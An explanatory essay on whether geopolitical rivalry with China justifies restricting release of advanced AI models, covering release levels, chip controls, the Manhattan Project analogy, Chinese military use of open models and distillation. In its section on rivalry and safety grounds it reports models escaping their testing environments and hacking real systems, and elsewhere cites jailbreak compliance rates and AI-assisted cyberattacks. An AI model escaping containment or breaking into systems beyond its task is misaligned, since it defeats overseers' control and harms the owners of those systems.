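# Whether geopolitical competition justifies restricting the release of advanced AI systems

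## What it means to restrict the release of an AI system

A release restriction is any rule or choice that delays, narrows or prevents access to an AI model that already exists. Companies restrict the release of their own models, and governments can order them to do so. In the United States, one reason people give for restrictions is competition with China. In its simplest form, the argument is that a US laboratory should hold back a newly trained model because releasing it would benefit China.

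Whether competition with China is a good reason to restrict the release of an AI system depends partly on facts about China, such as how soon its own developers would have something comparable. It also depends on what "release" means. A developer can release a model by selling access through a website or by publishing it for anyone to download, and a rival gets far more from the download.

### From internal use to open weights

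When training ends, a laboratory has a set of weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes weights as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. They are a very large collection of numbers stored in files. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but someone who obtains the files and has enough computing power can run the model without repeating that expense.

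A developer can let people use a model without giving them its weights. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the possibilities along a gradient of six levels, from fully closed to fully open, with staged, hosted, cloud-based and downloadable access in between. For the dispute about China, four positions matter most:

| Level of release | Who can use the model | Who can copy the weights | Who can monitor its use | Who can withdraw it |
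|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff, and any outside evaluators it admits | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Selected partners | Organisations the developer approves | The developer, and any partner that receives the weights | The developer, as long as it hosts the model | The developer, as long as it hosts the model |
| Hosted access | Anyone the developer accepts as a customer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
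| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Anyone | Nobody, beyond what each operator sees on its own machines | Nobody |

Restrictions can begin inside the company that develops the system. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the US laboratory had delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) while it strengthened monitoring and controls, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic has also given outside evaluators access similar to its employees'.

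Giving selected partners access to a model lets its developer look for faults before more people depend on it. It can also give the people who protect software and infrastructure a head start. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calls this second use a defender-first window, in which chosen defenders get the model for a time before the public does.

With a hosted model, the user's request goes to the developer's servers and only the answer comes back. The user may type into an app or connect other software to the model through an application programming interface (API). Researchers call this structured access, a term that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces to Toby Shevlane's work. The developer can enforce rules of use, watch for abuse, close an account or switch off the whole model. Anthropic disabled two models worldwide in June 2026 after an export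 order from the Commerce Department, as Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). But Commey points out that the provider may see users' prompts and outputs, and that prices or eligibility rules may shut some users out.

Users can run an open-weight model without going through its developer. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 as current examples, all of them Chinese. Some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others run on a personal device. Most developers publish the weights but not the training code or data, although people often call these models open source.

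Users of open weights can retrain a model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model or make users install a fix. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model, which makes it significantly harder for casual users to obtain, but anyone who has saved a copy can keep using and sharing it.

The largest loss of control therefore comes in moving from hosted access to open weights. In October 2026, the Chinese government proposed export controls that make a similar distinction. They would cover the deployment abroad of AI models containing restricted technology but exclude access through APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

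Keeping a model's weights private does not guarantee that a rival can't obtain them or imitate the model. Spies or criminals may steal the files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it cited research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. A rival may also train its own model on a hosted model's answers, a technique called distillation.

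### Four policies that people confuse

Public debate about China and AI tends to conflate four policies that apply to different things. Restricting release applies to one's own finished models. In late 2026, for example, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful uses of a model.

Restrictions on chip exports limit a rival's access to the hardware it needs to train and run its own models. According to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), the US rule on advanced chips for China took effect on 7 October 2022. Amodei wants tighter controls, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, names three bills that he backs: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. A government can enforce or drop such rules regardless of how much American laboratories release.

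Slowing development affects models that have not been built yet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. According to CyberScoop, he suggested two ways to slow development: limiting the computing power used for AI research, or blocking the training and deployment of new models until matching safeguards exist. A laboratory that withholds a model from customers can still use it to build the next one, so restricting release alone may do little to slow frontier development. To address this, Anthropic plans to experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses new frontier models to train later ones.

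A ban on Chinese models restricts what people at home may use, but it would leave the Chinese government with every model it already had. In July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering such a ban for American companies. The reports came soon after the debut of Kimi K3, which, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), approached the performance of American frontier models.

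Someone can consistently favour one of these policies and reject another. Amodei supports chip controls, has paused some of Anthropic's releases and says that the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He also favours slowing development somewhat but rejects stopping it entirely, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

That last reason shows why it matters which policy is under discussion. Rivalry with China is offered as a reason to restrict release, but usually as a reason to continue development. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) disagrees with Amodei about the pause and wants AI research and development to stop as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China. But if the talks failed and China seemed determined to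 race, Lifland would resume development, as slowly as the United States could manage without losing. Evidence about one policy also doesn't transfer to another. For instance, a finding that chip controls hold Chinese developers back would not show that withholding an American model does.

### Rivalry grounds and safety grounds

A restriction on release can rest on rivalry or on safety. The rivalry ground is the fear that the wrong state will gain from the model. The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency that examined open weights in 2024, warned that foreign governments could use American models to enhance "perhaps substantially, their military and intelligence capabilities". The safety ground is the fear that anyone might misuse the model, or that the model might act against its users' wishes. That last risk has become less hypothetical. CyberScoop reported that during the summer of 2026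 models from several companies escaped their internal testing environments, and that some hacked into real systems while pursuing an objective.

A developer might decide against general release of a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. It may fear that Chinese intelligence services would use the model against American networks. Or it may worry about criminals in any country, and about the model breaking into systems that nobody asked it to touch. The restriction looks the same from outside in both cases.

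The two grounds differ in what would end the restriction. Anthropic's pause rests on safety. Amodei wrote that the company's classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, and the pause lasts until they are. If the pause had rested on rivalry with China, better classifiers would not have been enough to end it, because a Chinese company could still learn from the model's harmless answers. It would naturally have ended when Chinese developers had an equally good model, whatever the state of the classifiers.

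Safety concerns also give a reason to seek China's cooperation on restricting releases, while rivalry leads towards keeping China out. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Amodei wrote that for risks of misuse and misalignment, it makes no difference whether an open-weight model comes from China or anywhere else. He proposed safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models and said the tests would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that a month earlier he had called on the US government to make testing mandatory for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

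Many people, including Amodei, worry about both safety and geopolitical rivalry. These are separate reasons to restrict a model's release, though it is tempting to let each make up for weaknesses in the other. A good safety argument for withholding a model does not show that rivalry is also a good reason. If the safety argument fails, because tests find the model harmless or the safeguards work, rivalry alone has to justify the restriction.

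### What it takes to justify a restriction

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) looked at practice in the European Union, the United States, China, the United Kingdom and international forums, and found no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release advanced models openly. Even without such standards, a restriction is justified in the ordinary sense only if it achieves its aim, does more good than harm, and no available alternative would do better. It is not enough that China is a rival and would like to have the model.

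When the reason for restricting release is geopolitical rivalry, the aim is for China to have less capability than it otherwise would, or to get it later. Any estimate of that effect has to account for substitutes, meaning other models, however obtained, that are good enough for the same purpose. Commey starts from the premise that withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to a comparable capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar idea called marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. It also gives a reason for caution about judging releases this way, which is that a long series of releases can greatly increase total risk even if each adds little.

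The harm from a restriction falls mostly on people who have nothing to do with the rivalry. Open weights let researchers study and adapt models they could never afford to train, and let users keep sensitive data on their own machines. The NTIA thought wide availability could strengthen cooperation with allies and deepen ties with developing countries, so a restriction may also harm diplomatic relations.

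Commey works out how the balance stands in one important case, where a hostile state already has an adequate substitute. Releasing the weights with safeguards then does more good than keeping control of the model if

Δb + Δh − Δm > ρΔI.

Here Δb is the change in general benefits per year, and Δh is the yearly harm that domestic defenders prevent because they have the model. Δm is the added yearly harm from misuse by opportunists. ΔI is a one-time loss from being unable to recall the weights, and the discount rate ρ converts it into a yearly amount. With Commey's illustrative values, a discount rate of 0.35 and a one-time loss of 0.38, release is the better choice once the net yearly gain on the left exceeds about 0.13 in the same units.

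The hostile state's gain does not appear in the inequality, because the state has the same capability under either policy. The misuse and lasting losses that control avoids can still justify it, but those belong to the safety ground. The result depends on the substitute being fully adequate. Commey's model treats access as all or nothing, whereas a real substitute might be adequate for finding software flaws but useless for carrying out an attack unaided. In that case, a restriction could still deny the state a system that can carry out attacks unaided.

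Even a restriction that works and does more good than harm may be the wrong choice if another measure would achieve as much with less harm. Some alternatives are less restrictive forms of release. An objection to publishing a model's weights may barely apply to offering the same model on monitored servers, and giving defenders a period of early access is less restrictive than permanent control. Other alternatives don't restrict release at all. Amodei's chief fear is that authoritarian governments will build stronger models than the United States has, and he considers it irrelevant to that danger whether those governments publish their weights. He thinks the most efficient and direct remedy is to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. Someone who shares his fear but wants to withhold American models would have to show what withholding them adds once chip controls are in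 place.

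## The argument from rivalry with China, premise by premise

People who want to withhold AI models because of China often put their case as an analogy or a slogan. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. Advanced AI gives a state great military or political power.
2. It would be worse for the Chinese government to have the best systems than for the United States to have them.
3. Releasing a model passes some of its capability to China.
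4. Restricting release would delay China by a useful amount of time.
5. No cheaper measure would do as well.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. The first two, that AI brings power and that China is a dangerous rival, don't by themselves give a reason to withhold any particular model. Few advocates defend all five, and they disagree about what to withhold.

### Who holds which version

The best-known version comes from Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early backer of OpenAI. In March 2024, another investor, Marc Andreessen, accused him of lobbying to ban open-source AI. Khosla replied, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" and added that AI was more serious for national security than the Manhattan Project (Confino, 2024, *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*). In an interview that December, he confirmed that he had been lobbying against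 open release of state-of-the-art models and said he had spoken to the CIA and many senators (Joaquin, 2024, *If You Want Something, Try To Make It Happen*). He also said in the interview that he would prefer China to publish its research and the United States not to.

Khosla does not want to slow AI development, because he considers enemy states a far bigger danger than the technology. He said in 2026 that whoever wins the AI race will gain economic power and influence in regions such as Southeast Asia and Latin America (Gordon, 2026, *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla, a vocal Trump critic, agrees with the president*).

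Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was more worried about theft. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and superintelligence, which would far surpass them. In one essay, *Lock down the labs*, he called on American laboratories to protect their model weights and "algorithmic secrets", the research findings that let a developer get more from the same computing power. He thought protecting the secrets was more urgent, and that they were worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. He wanted data centres cut off from outside networks, vetted and monitored staff, and constant test attacks by the National Security Agency or a similar body.

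Aschenbrenner's reasoning also applies to companies that choose to publish their models, though he was not writing about them, because posting weights online gives away what he wanted to keep from spies. His reasoning does not rule out hosted access, since he expected laboratories to run their models for users in equally secure data centres.

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, asked for a narrower restriction in Senate testimony on 2 December 2025. Chhabra (2025), *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, urged Congress and the administration to consider limiting access to frontier models by companies headquartered in China. Anthropic had adopted such a rule that September and extended it to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere. Chhabra argued that Chinese companies were using foreign subsidiaries to reach American models, while Chinese law could still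 compel them to help the army and intelligence services. His proposal would restrict release because of rivalry with China, but would not affect other customers. He also told the senators that chips and the tools for making them mattered more than anything else the United States could control.

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible outcomes of the competition. In the first, the United States closes loopholes in its chip controls, disrupts Chinese distillation and promotes American AI abroad. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, so China does not match that year's big advances until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the United States does not act, and Chinese models trail by only a few months. China compensates by adopting AI faster at home and selling cheap systems abroad. Anthropic uses the scenarios to illustrate policy choices and assigns them no probabilities.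 Neither scenario depends on whether American developers publish their weights.

### How much power AI gives a state

Aschenbrenner makes the boldest claim about power. In *The free world must prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he imagines a billion superintelligent scientists compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years fought Iraq. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had at least 20,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and could even let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear forces. He thinks a lead of months might be enough if AI systems began to improve themselves very quickly, which researchers call an intelligence explosion.

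Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the leading state would be far enough ahead in AI to dominate its rivals. If AI progress were measured in levels, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. The leader may struggle to open a wide gap, because rivals can distil its models, steal its weights or sabotage its data centres. An intelligence explosion could widen the gap quickly, but it would also raise the chance that the leader loses control of its own systems, in which case no government would have the advantage.

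One premise of the argument for restricting release is that AI can give a state substantial power, though not necessarily world domination. There is good evidence for this premise. Chhabra testified that a group sponsored by the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 organisations in 2025, and that the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, with early access to its Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker could use the same capability to find such bugs before the developers do.

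However, the weaker claim makes restriction harder to justify. Almost any harm that secrecy does to researchers, businesses and allies would be acceptable if losing the race meant permanent subjection, but that harm counts for much more if losing means facing a rival with better hacking tools.

The claim also applies to only some models. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought that stealing the weights of GPT-4 would not help China much. His worst fear was the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, since China could use it to start its own intelligence explosion. Such a model is closer now. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that the early stages of such a feedback loop are arguably visible in the work that coding agents already do for AI developers. Still, anyone who relies on Aschenbrenner's argument has to show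 that the model in question can do AI research by itself.

### The Manhattan Project comparison

AI models differ from atomic bombs in ways that matter for secrecy. The obvious answer to Khosla's question, that nobody would have published the plans for the bomb in 1945, therefore doesn't settle whether to release AI models.

In one respect, open release looks worse than Khosla's comparison suggests. A government with complete plans for a bomb would still have needed uranium or plutonium, and enormous plants to produce them, but anyone who downloads a model's weights has the finished product. Aschenbrenner compares the theft of weights to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. A copied model still needs chips, and a great many of them to run on a large scale. Chips are therefore somewhat like uranium, which is a reason to control them as well as the weights.

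AI is also a commercial product. The Manhattan Project had a single customer, but AI companies sell to the public, and much of what a country gains from AI comes from wide use. Businesses gain nothing from a model they can't use, whereas a stored bomb can still deter an enemy. Anthropic counts adoption at home and distribution abroad among the four fronts of the competition with China. Andreessen replied to Khosla that "AI isn't nukes, it's math". China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

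Secrets about AI models also age quickly, and Aschenbrenner's best historical example shows why that matters. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite might work as a moderator, which slows neutrons in a reactor. His colleague Leo Szilard pressed him not to publish, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. Early the next year the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it would not work. With no American result to correct the error, the German project pursued heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner believes this mistake doomed the project.

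Secrecy about graphite worked because the Germans had made a mistake and had nobody else's figures to check against. The secret was also as useful in 1945 as in 1940, whereas an AI model loses its advantage as soon as other developers have one as good. Khosla implicitly concedes this, since his proposal covers only state-of-the-art models and would stop applying to each one as better models appeared. Governments do not declassify bomb designs when better ones appear. He also welcomed OpenAI's decision to delay a model by a month or two so that security officials could examine it, which is closer to a staged release than to wartime secrecy. He thought this might allow open-source AI to coexist with national security.

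The graphite comparison fits unpublished research methods better than it fits finished models, because a method can improve every later model, as the graphite result could have helped every later reactor. But a method stays secret only until a rival discovers it independently.

### What it means for China to have a model

"China" can mean the army, the police, private companies or the public, and an open release reaches all of them.

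Military use gives the strongest reason for concern. Anthropic writes that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) already buys commercial Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. The analyst Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), replies that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with few or no military links. He thinks that Americans misunderstand "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of using civilian technology for military purposes. Both accounts may be right, because an army can use a model whose developer intended it only for civilian customers. What the PLA can do with a model matters more for decisions about release than what its developer intended.

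Police use of AI would mainly harm people in China. Anthropic argues that authoritarian rulers have always depended on human enforcers, and that powerful AI may free them from this limit. Aschenbrenner fears that robot police and soldiers who never disobey could make a dictatorship permanent. But the tools Anthropic describes in Xinjiang are facial recognition, biometric databases and communications monitoring, none of which requires the world's best language model. Withholding such a model might therefore do little for the people under surveillance.

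The argument is different for Chinese companies and the public. Someone who shares Khosla's idea of an economic war will count a Chinese company's gain as an American loss. Triolo complains that American policy ignores what AI could do for medicine and green technology, in China and elsewhere. Chhabra described the contest as one between systems of government, not peoples, and called Chinese entrepreneurs and consumers who want the best AI victims of the Communist Party's policies. If he is right, their loss of access is a harmful side effect of restriction.

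The second premise also compares China with the United States. Aschenbrenner bases the comparison on his trust in institutions that allow competition and the correction of errors, not on American virtue, and admits that he does not know the Chinese leadership's intentions. Anthropic adds that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions, and reports that only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation as of 2025. It also cites US government tests using a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around safeguards, in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

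Rendall and colleagues point out, however, that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. The advantage of the United States having this technology comes from elections, courts and companies' freedom to refuse government demands, and it shrinks if those weaken. Gordon describes a dispute in early 2026 over whether the US government could use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon later designated the company a supply-chain risk.

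A post on the forum LessWrong, *China won't win the AI race*, suggests that a Chinese lead in AI might even be safer if the main danger is an AI that nobody can control, because a party preoccupied with keeping power might be quicker to stop such a system. The author, who disclaims expertise, cites two signs that Beijing is willing to slow AI down: its refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips and court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI. This evidence is weak, since a wish for self-sufficiency would explain the first and a wish for stable employment would explain the second. The author also concedes that officials under an authoritarian government may hide a problem instead of reporting it, as at Chernobyl.

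The second premise is that it would be worse for China to have the best systems than for America to have them. This is reasonable where the army and the security services are concerned, but an open release produces neither outcome. Once an American company publishes its weights, both countries have the model. The United States loses its lead, which is a smaller loss than falling behind.

With equal models, the United States would fall behind only if China had some other advantage. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China might build larger data centres than the United States and proceed with less caution, so equal models could be enough for it to win. But an analysis that Anthropic cited in 2026 estimated that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. If that is right, China would have much less capacity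 than the United States to exploit a model that both of them held.

### The case against the race framing

Much of the argument's urgency comes from the belief that the United States and China are racing towards AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* that Beijing puts long-term development first. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), which draws on research he co-wrote, gives details. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and focuses on using AI across the economy. The government has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a serious state project to build AGI would require. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that do talk about AGI, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

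Chhabra reads the evidence differently, citing an April 2025 speech in which Xi Jinping told the Politburo to "face up to the gap" in core technologies. He sees a country mobilising to catch up and overtake. The public record doesn't rule out a secret programme, and Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to what China says and does in public. But a country can want to lead in an important industry without planning to reach superintelligence first.

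Critics also argue that racing is a mistake even for a selfish country. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the reasoning with a table of payoffs, in which only the order of the numbers matters:

| Outcome for one country | Value to it, on the racing view | Value after their revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |

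On the racing view, a country does better by racing whether its rival holds back (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and end up worse off than if neither had. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower value to a mutual race, because of the risks of war and loss of control, and to racing alone, because a decisive advantage is uncertain. With these values, a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back.

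Even with the revised numbers, racing never does worse than holding back, and it still does better if the rival races. The case against racing therefore depends on how each country's behaviour affects the other's, which the table leaves out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races persuades its rival to do the same, while one that holds back can use deterrence and offers of cooperation to keep the rival from starting.

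There is some evidence that talk of a race affects debate in China. Transformer reports that at a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the new US AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. Triolo fears that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, using chips made in Taiwan, it might even take action against the island that it otherwise would not.

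This is a strong case against hurrying development but a weaker one against withholding models. In 2024 a US congressional commission proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Katzke and Futerman recount in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). Someone could oppose that programme and still want to keep a particular model away from the PLA, because even an army with no interest in AGI could use a model that finds flaws in software. But if Washington withheld models expressly to stay ahead of China, Beijing might take that as a sign that a race was under way. Triolo wants the whole industry to move to open weights, partly so that governments can see how close anyone is to AGI.

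Critics of the idea of an AI race with China often ask who profits from it. Khosla's firm put $50 million into OpenAI, whose hosted models compete with free ones, in 2019. OpenAI was then valued at $1 billion, and by March 2026 it was valued at $780 billion. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which Andreessen co-founded, funded a website warning that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls export controls misguided, while Anthropic supports those controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors. Aschenbrenner now runs a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation with close links to Anthropic. These interests are a reason to check claims that outsiders can't easily verify, such as a company's account of how much its rivals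 distil from its models, but they don't show that any premise is false. Nvidia and Anthropic both stand to gain from the policies they recommend, but they recommend opposite policies on chips, so a financial interest in a policy can't be enough to show that the case for it is wrong.

### Whether a cheaper measure would do as well

Amodei takes the rivalry as seriously as Khosla does, yet he opposes a ban on open weights. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement, he wrote that the most dangerous model might be one that Chinese developers train in secret and give only to the PLA, for drones, and the Ministry of State Security, for surveillance. Rules about open release would not affect such a model, because nobody would release it. He also fears misuse and misalignment.

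He proposes three measures. The first is tighter chip controls. Models improve with computing power and China makes few advanced chips, so he concludes that it cannot build stronger models than the United States without American hardware. The second is action against large-scale distillation, which he thinks can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. Both measures mainly address his first fear. The third, mandatory safety testing, addresses his second fear, so the justification for any restriction that followed from a test would be safety rather than rivalry.

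He accepts that AI brings power and that it would be worse if China had the best systems. His concern about distillation shows that he thinks others can copy capabilities even from hosted models. He can consistently reject an open-weights ban because he thinks other measures deal with the danger more directly.

Someone who shares Amodei's view can oppose a general ban on open weights and still want the most capable American models to stay on their developers' servers. Amodei was answering accusations that Anthropic wanted such a ban. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have created thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the answers of American models. If the answers are worth that much effort, the weights must be worth more, and a developer can't cut off access to published weights by closing accounts.

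Chip controls must also work if they are to replace restrictions on release. Anthropic's own paper lists serious failures. US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their leading models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which the controls did not cover. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close that gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. Rendall and colleagues note that the US government has also repeatedly loosened the controls, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200. A laboratory has more control over release, because it can decide whether to publish its own weights but cannot enforce export law.

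Triolo disputes that chip controls are cheap. He estimates that the disruption to the semiconductor industry has cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and he counts China's restrictions on rare earth exports as retaliation.

How well chip controls can replace secrecy depends on how China would use the model. Running millions of copies across an economy, or training a stronger successor, would take a huge number of chips, so a shortage would limit both. Searching one target's software for flaws might take only a few servers, which chip controls would hardly affect. The claim that no less burdensome measure would work as well is therefore most plausible for models that are dangerous even when only a few copies are running.

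## What a rival gains from a released model

The argument's third premise is that releasing a model passes some of its capability to China. This can happen in several ways, but China can also gain some capability from models their developers never released.

| Channel | What the rival gets | What it still lacks | Whether restricting release closes the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | The whole model, permanently, with freedom to change it | Chips to run many copies, and the data and methods for building a successor | Yes, for that model |
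| Use of a hosted model | Answers and finished work | The weights, privacy from the provider, and any assurance that access will last | Only if the developer stops selling the model widely |
| Distillation | Training data that teaches selected skills | A strong model of its own to train, and any skill the answers don't convey | Only if the developer stops selling the model widely |
| Published methods | Ideas that can improve every later model | Chips, data and practical experience | No |
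| Theft | Weights, research secrets or data | Chips | No, and it may strengthen the motive |

### Downloaded weights

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, explained that someone who obtains a finished model saves the cost of training, months of research and the work of an expert team. Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was describing theft, but a free download has the same effect. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, notes that a thief can use weights at once, whereas trade secrets often take a lot of further work to exploit.

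A rival that downloads a model's weights still lacks the means to build the next model, because the weights don't show the data or the sequence of training steps that produced them.

A developer that withholds a model's weights keeps China from getting them, unless someone steals the files. How much this denies China depends on what else Chinese users can download. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026) reports that American companies once led in open models but have lost that lead to Chinese ones. An American open model that is weaker than the best Chinese one adds little to what China has. Release would therefore help China substantially only if the American model were clearly better, as are the ones that the leading laboratories now keep on their own servers.

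### What the Chinese military has done with American open models

In the best-known case, a June 2024 paper by six Chinese researchers described how they had adapted Llama 2 13B, a small open-weight model from Meta, into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. The researchers came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body, according to a Reuters story in the Taipei Times (2024). According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open-source Llama model*, they said ChatBIT performed about 90 per cent as well as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model. A model with 13 billion parameters is unlikely to have come so close to GPT-4 in general, so the figure presumably reflects a narrow set of tasks. The published research discusses potential uses, but that is not evidence that any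 military unit relied on the tool.

Llama saved these researchers the work of training a base model, but they would not have needed Llama for long. By November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University were adapting Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese model with more than five times as many parameters as the Llama model, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

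Later evidence suggests the PLA uses whatever models are available. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) judged that the PLA very likely used models from Meta and OpenAI alongside Chinese ones from DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, Alibaba and Tsinghua University. PLA patent applications describe using generative AI to process satellite images and to write intelligence reports from public information. Jamestown Foundation researchers have found dozens of PLA procurement contracts for systems that run on DeepSeek's models, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*.

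In the publicly known cases, American open weights gave Chinese military researchers a convenient start, but the researchers could soon have gotten most of what they gained from a Chinese company's model. Secret projects may have gained more. No American laboratory has recently published a model well ahead of every Chinese one, so there is little public evidence about what would happen if one did.

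### Using a hosted model

A rival can do harm with a hosted model without having its weights. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool to carry out attacks. Lohn points out that the techniques were familiar and that the AI helped by trying many approaches.

The user also has to show the provider what it is doing, which is a serious drawback for an army. AskFuzz's *China uses US AI models for military defense systems*, a summary of a Reuters investigation, describes researchers who considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They used GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to summarise software code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries so that the finished system could run entirely inside military networks.

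American companies such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, try to keep Chinese users out, and the Chinese government also blocks many American AI services. Users get around both barriers through relays known as transfer stations, which pass requests to an American model and hide where they came from. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by the Washington think tank SCSP, cautions that using a relay does not prove that a customer is training a rival model. Many customers may just want to use the product. But the relays weaken Chhabra's case for limiting Chinese companies' access, because such a limit makes access riskier and less convenient without preventing it.

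### How distillation works

In distillation, developers call the stronger model the teacher and the one that learns from its answers the student. In outline:

1. The developer starts with a student that has already learnt language and general knowledge from a very large body of text.
2. It gives the teacher many questions or tasks of the kind that it wants the student to master.
3. It keeps the useful answers and discards the rest.
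4. It trains the student to produce those answers itself.

For a question x and a teacher's answer consisting of the words y₁, y₂, … yₙ, the last step adjusts the student's weights to reduce the quantity

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the words of the answer and p is the probability that the student gives to each word, given the question and the words before it. (Models actually work with tokens, which may be parts of words.) L falls as the student finds the teacher's answer more probable. After enough examples, the student tends to answer new questions of the same kind as the teacher would.

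Developers can also use the teacher as a judge. The teacher scores the student's attempts at a task, and training reinforces whatever scored well. DeepSeek effectively used Claude this way, according to Just Security.

Distillation is common and often legitimate. Toner notes that Google researchers developed the original version in 2015 for image and speech recognition, and that Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. The dispute is over developers who break a competitor's terms of service by distilling its model, often through false accounts.

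Distillation saves computing power because the follower does not have to repeat the leader's search for what works. Research and experiments, many of which lead nowhere, consume most of the computing power at many frontier developers, according to Mahmood. Training on the finished model's good answers gives the follower some of the benefit of that work. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to train repeatedly on the answer to one expensive query.

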